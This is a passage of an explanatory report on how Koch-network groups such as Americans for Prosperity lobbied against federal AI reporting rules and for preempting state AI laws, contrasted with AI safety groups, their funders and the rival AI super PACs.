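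Some of the Trust's education grants probably support AI too. Khan Academy, which offers an AI tutor along with its free online lessons, received $5.8 million in 2024, slightly more than the Abundance Institute did. The money was for general operations, so the share spent on the tutor is unknown.

Stand Together also backs NextLadder Ventures, along with the Gates Foundation, Ballmer Group and others. Together, the funders plan to spend $1 billion over 15 years on AI tools for frontline workers, such as social services staff with large caseloads. Spread evenly, that would be about $67 million a year, roughly ten times what the Trust gave the seven technology-policy specialists in 2024, but only part of it would be Koch money.

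## How the network fights over AI law, and how safety groups oppose it

Americans for Prosperity (AFP) opposed President Biden's executive order on AI the day he signed it, October 30, 2023. The order invoked the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives presidents emergency powers over industry. In AFP's *President Biden’s Executive Order on AI Reinforces His Administration’s Hostility* (2023), the analyst James Czerniawski said the order's broad oversight "risks hamstringing AI's promise" and accused the White House of copying Europe. He approved of one part of the order, which would let more high-skilled workers into the country.

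AFP Foundation disputed the order's legal basis. It requested government records on the use of emergency powers (*AFP Foundation Launches FOIA Investigation of Biden Overreach on AI*, 2023) and sued when the agencies didn't reply (*AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden’s AI Overreach*, 2024). Its analyst Thomas Kimbrell said that any regulation of AI should come from Congress.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule under the order, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). It would have required companies to report on their development of advanced models and large computing clusters. Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) asked the department to withdraw it. The foundation again objected partly to the use of emergency powers, an objection that a law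 passed by Congress would have resolved. But it also argued that the reports would deter innovation and put companies' secrets at risk, and those objections would apply to a reporting law too.

Safety-focused groups wanted the rule kept or strengthened. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from AI, proposed broader quarterly reports, a confidential channel for workers at AI companies and a registry of advanced chips (Chaudhry, 2024). The Center for AI Policy praised the reporting process in its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models*. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, in January 2025.

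Many others took AFP's side in these years. In 2024 Politico described a loosely coordinated lobbying campaign, led by IBM and Meta, that presented AI as a business opportunity more than an existential danger and warned that strict safety rules would help China. Politico listed Charles Koch, the chipmaker Nvidia and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz among the participants. Representative Jay Obernolte, who had talked with IBM and its allies for months, told Politico that federal licenses for the most advanced AI would be "the wrong path." Because so many companies made the same case, no one can say how much difference Koch's money made.

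### What AFP asked of the Trump administration

With Trump in office, AFP began to propose policies of its own. In a March 2025 comment on the planned AI Action Plan, Americans for Prosperity (2025) counted more than 800 state proposals to regulate AI that year, about 11 a day. It asked the White House to press for a moratorium that would give Congress and federal regulators a "learning period." It also wanted protection for open-source models, enforcement against harmful uses after they occur, and "sandboxes" in which companies could test products under looser rules.

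The count of 800 bills overstates the burden on companies, which have to comply only with bills that become law. AFP named only one state, Colorado, that had passed a comprehensive AI law.

After Trump released his AI plan in July, AFP's Brent Gardner praised it in *AFP Applauds White House Directive on AI* (2025) for removing regulatory obstacles and embracing open-source development, and asked Congress to write it into law. Without a law, a later president could undo the plan, as Trump undid Biden's order.

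In September the White House asked which existing federal rules were holding AI back. In its October reply, Americans for Prosperity (2025) complained about outdated rules in general but didn't name one to repeal. Most of the reply addressed other issues. Citing more than 1,000 state bills, it called for a temporary federal moratorium on new AI regulations. It also criticized the GAIN AI Act, which would make American chipmakers fill domestic orders before foreign ones, and asked federal agencies to stay open to public records requests as they adopt AI, which few safety advocates would oppose.

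AFP claimed in the same letter that a moratorium "would not infringe upon state authority." This is hard to accept, since a moratorium's purpose is to stop states from making certain laws.

### The moratorium on state AI laws

The idea of a moratorium seems to have come from a grantee, not from AFP. The R Street Institute's *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* traces it to a post Adam Thierer wrote for the institute's website in 2024. AFP took up the idea in March 2025. Thierer proposed it to a working group of the House Energy and Commerce Committee on April 3, in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. Six weeks later, the full committee approved a moratorium as part of the budget package Republicans called the One Big Beautiful Bill, which the House passed on May 22.

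The House text would have stopped states and cities from enforcing AI-specific laws for ten years. In *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, Frazier and Thierer (2025) stressed that states could still enforce general laws on fraud, discrimination, privacy and defective products, as well as requirements that applied equally to AI and to other systems doing a comparable job.

Opponents often ignored these exceptions. Demand Progress (2025), a progressive advocacy group, warned that a company could deliberately design a harmful algorithm and remain "unaccountable to lawmakers and the public," although victims could still have sued under general law. The group's argument about evidence was stronger, because a regulator can't enforce discrimination law against a hiring algorithm without some way to see how it works, and the moratorium would have blocked many of the transparency rules that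 make this possible.

The exception for comparable systems would have been of little use for the risks that most concern safety groups. A state can write a hiring law that covers both software and human recruiters. But no ordinary product is comparable to a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, so any law requiring a safety plan for such a model would have to target AI.

Support for the moratorium went well beyond the Koch network. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), which is unrelated to Stand Together's similarly named business league, published a letter from business associations backing the full ten years. Within days of the committee vote, civil rights and consumer groups had objected to the moratorium in the National Consumer Law Center's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025).

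Senators then tried a compromise that would spare child safety laws and other general laws unless they placed an "undue" or "disproportionate" burden on AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that this made matters worse, because states would have to prove that their laws passed the test. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. *AI Regulation and Federalism*, from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, describes the idea as losing support as quickly as it had gained it.

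### Preemption without a statute

Supporters of the ban tried again that autumn to pass it in the annual defense bill. Demand Progress organized a letter of opposition from more than 250 groups, and the National Association of Attorneys General (2025) published another from a bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general. Congress again left the ban out.

Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on December 11, 2025, that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, objected in *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership* that the administration was attacking state laws well before any federal framework existed to replace them.

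The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an AFP ally, also had doubts. In *After AI Executive Order, Taxpayer Watchdog Calls for Congressionally Enacted National AI*, it approved of the order's aim but criticized the "weaponization of federal funding." AFP was more forgiving in a letter it sent to Congress seven weeks after the order. *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026) praised Trump's foresight and didn't mention his use of broadband money. AFP had been much less patient with Biden's unilateral action. The letter did ask Congress to legislate, which is consistent with what Kimbrell had said in 2023.

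The letter had 43 signers. Alliance for the Future's *Why We Signed the Coalition Letter on Federal AI Preemption* says AFP led the effort. The LIBRE Initiative and Concerned Veterans for America, two other Koch network groups, also signed, as did Neil Chilson for the Abundance Institute and Thierer for R Street. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance signed despite its criticism of the order.

The signers asked for temporary preemption but didn't say how many years it should last. AFP's favorite precedent also began as a temporary measure but became permanent. In its March 2025 comment, AFP cited the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which banned certain internet taxes, and approved of Congress's decisions to pass it in 1998 and make it permanent in 2016.

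In March 2026 the White House published a framework for legislation. AFP, LIBRE and the Abundance Institute were among 32 groups that endorsed it in a letter published by Independent Women (2026). The signatories blamed state bills on a "fear-based narrative pushed by activists", but accepted that states should keep enforcing laws that protect children and consumers. R Street didn't sign this letter, though that alone doesn't show it disagreed.

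Congress has since moved toward a compromise that gives AFP less. In June, Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft that would preempt some state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Obernolte and Trahan's bill, the FRONTIER Act, followed in July. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026), it would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

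On November 19, Trahan called instead for "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal law does. A floor wouldn't create the single predictable standard AFP has asked for, because California could still have stricter rules than Texas.

As of late November 2026, Congress had passed no law overriding state AI laws. The Federal Trade Commission had proposed a policy statement suggesting that federal law already overrides some of them, including Colorado's, but the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no such power. Colorado had already replaced its law with a weaker one in May. Democrats will take control of the House in January. In the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026), Daniel Castro writes that Congress can follow either progressives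 and populists who want to restrain technology companies or moderates who want to speed up adoption. He presents the second path as the pragmatic one. His center is part of ITIF, a minor Stand Together Trust grantee.

### The state laws that passed

While Congress argued, three large states passed safety laws for developers of the most capable models. AFP had celebrated when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier attempt, California's SB 1047, in 2024. AFP called the bill "extraordinarily bad" and said it would create a massive bureaucracy.

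Newsom signed a milder successor, SB 53, in September 2025. In a letter to the White House four weeks later, AFP warned that California could set national standards, but didn't name the new law. Thierer had already told Congress that American developers risked being squeezed between European regulation and what he called the ["Sacramento Effect"]. In September he urged Congress to act promptly at a hearing on whether the country faced a national strategy or, in the words of the hearing's title, "Californication."

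Frazier and Thierer argued that without a moratorium, each state would demand its own reports and audits, and that the costs would fall hardest on small laboratories and start-ups. They cited New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois bill as examples. New York later passed the RAISE Act, and Illinois enacted a different bill, SB 315, in July 2026.

The final laws largely avoid burdening start-ups. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York's law applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. California gives developers 15 days to report. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) adds that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is stronger, since a large developer must now follow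 different rules in different states. But three similar laws are a much smaller burden than the 1,000 bills in AFP's letter would suggest.

### What safety-focused groups want, and who pays them

The two sides have given quite different answers to the same questions.

| Question | AFP and its allies | Safety-focused groups |
|---|---|---|
| Should developers of advanced models report to the government? | No; withdraw the 2024 rule | Yes, and some wanted more reporting |
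| Should Congress block state AI laws? | Yes, at least temporarily | Not without adequate federal safeguards |
| What should developers have to do? | Obey existing law, with enforcement after harm occurs | Publish safety plans and report serious incidents |

In early 2026 two of these groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, backed bills in the Republican states of Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah that would make AI companies publish safety plans. According to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026), the two groups spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying in Nebraska between January and mid-March. Encode also gave $10,000 to a Utah legislator's campaign days before he introduced a bill it supported.

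Much of the safety groups' money comes from a few rich donors. The best known is Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who funds Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. In 2022 it set aside nearly $3 million for the first Horizon fellows, who went to work on AI in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks such as RAND. RAND later took money from Stand Together Trust as well. Nick Beckstead, who leads the Secure AI Project, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy, but the project doesn't disclose its donors. Encode's founder said in 2023 that the group's main funding came from the philanthropies of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar.

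Opponents have circulated much larger figures. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, attributed $5.9 billion in spending to a network of donors around Coefficient Giving, including $611 million to candidates, political groups and AI safety organizations. A technology blogger called the presentation deceptive in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. Even the $611 million figure mixes campaign donations with grants to nonprofits, so it can't be compared with the $6.5 million that Stand Together Trust gave technology-policy specialists in 2024.

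Safety groups also have allies who care little about extinction. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute listed Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders among those who had endorsed a common set of AI priorities, including keeping humans in charge and holding AI companies accountable. Many members of this coalition are worried about jobs, children or the power of large companies, so AFP's phrase about "fear" doesn't describe it very well.

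### The AI super PACs are a separate fight

The largest sums in AI politics come from the AI industry, which is divided. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs funded mainly by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants national rules and opposes candidates who favor stricter state laws. Public First supports such candidates, and Anthropic gave $20 million to its sister nonprofit, Public First Action. Leading the Future had spent $23.5 million on congressional races by June 2026, and Public First's committees had spent $16.6 million, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*. Both sides spent heavily on the Manhattan primary of Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act.

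Totals for the whole industry can combine money from both sides of the fight over regulation. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million given to super PACs and similar groups for the midterms, including Anthropic's money for the side that wants more regulation. In July, Axios' *AI+ Government* described groups focused on safety and transparency as far behind industry in fundraising. That month, Public First Action started a $15 million effort to win over Republicans, according to Baeza Garcia's *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (2026).

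AFP Action, the Koch network's super PAC, spent far more than either side had by June, but there is no good evidence that it spent the money on AI. In September it announced $5.3 million in digital ads for Republicans in five Senate races, which the Washington Examiner's *Koch-affiliated AFP Action launches seven-figure midterm ad campaign targeting five Senate races* presented as ordinary party support. Its biggest donors are Koch companies and nonprofits, not AI developers.

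The Koch network and the industry work together on policy. Build American AI, the advocacy arm of Leading the Future, signed both of the 2026 letters that AFP signed, as did the trade groups NetChoice and the Consumer Technology Association. Signing the same letters is open cooperation on a shared goal, and it doesn't show that either side funds the other. Many others also lobby on AI. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that 3,570 of the 13,699 federal lobbyists registered in 2025, more than a quarter, worked on AI.

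### Whose interests?

Critics accuse both sides of serving business interests. DeSmog argues that AFP's AI policy would help Koch, Inc. sell fossil fuels, because data centers need a lot of electricity, much of which may come from natural gas. Koch, Inc. also builds data centers. Neither AFP nor the company responded to DeSmog's request for comment.

AFP's published reasoning is about energy supply. In its March 2025 comment, it argued that slow permits and excessive caution keep all kinds of energy projects from getting built. For example, it said that only one new nuclear reactor had gone from license to completion in almost half a century. It also discussed data centers that generate their own power from batteries, fuel cells or renewables, and suggested opening federal land to them. The argument doesn't favor fossil fuels over other sources, although one of its examples of delay was a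 gas pipeline.

DeSmog has stronger evidence in AFP's $20 million campaign for the One Big Beautiful Bill, which cut tax credits for clean energy and required new oil and gas lease sales. Making solar and wind more expensive seems at odds with the aim of powering data centers quickly. AFP could reply that it opposes subsidies on principle, as the Koch network has said for years. Still, the policies would probably benefit Koch, Inc. whatever AFP's motives. DeSmog's charge is much weaker for AFP's opposition to safety rules on AI models, because an oil refiner has less to gain from defeating those rules.

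The matching charge against safety groups concerns Anthropic. David Sacks, while serving as Trump's AI adviser, accused the company of a ["regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering"], meaning that it stirs up fear to win rules that hurt its competitors. In September 2026, Crozier reported in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that organizations warning about AI have backing from the company's allies. Some of the groups do have a financial link to Anthropic, because Moskovitz, who funds them, was an early investor in the company.

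The groups deny that donors direct their work. The Tarbell Center pays for journalists to cover AI in newsrooms and gets some of its money from the Future of Life Institute. Responding to a similar, earlier Washington Examiner report, *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, its director, Cillian Crosson, said that the center "maintains strict editorial independence" and that its fellows and their newsrooms have complete autonomy. Encode told the Examiner that it is nonpartisan and works with both parties, and the Secure AI Project said that the public overwhelmingly supports guardrails in every state where the group works.

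Neither of the last two replies addresses the money. But the capture theory also has a problem, because the laws these groups support apply to Anthropic and exempt most of its smaller competitors. Anthropic might still gain if the rules slowed a large rival more than they slowed Anthropic. A donor can also shape the debate by choosing which sincere people to pay, as with the Koch network's grantees.
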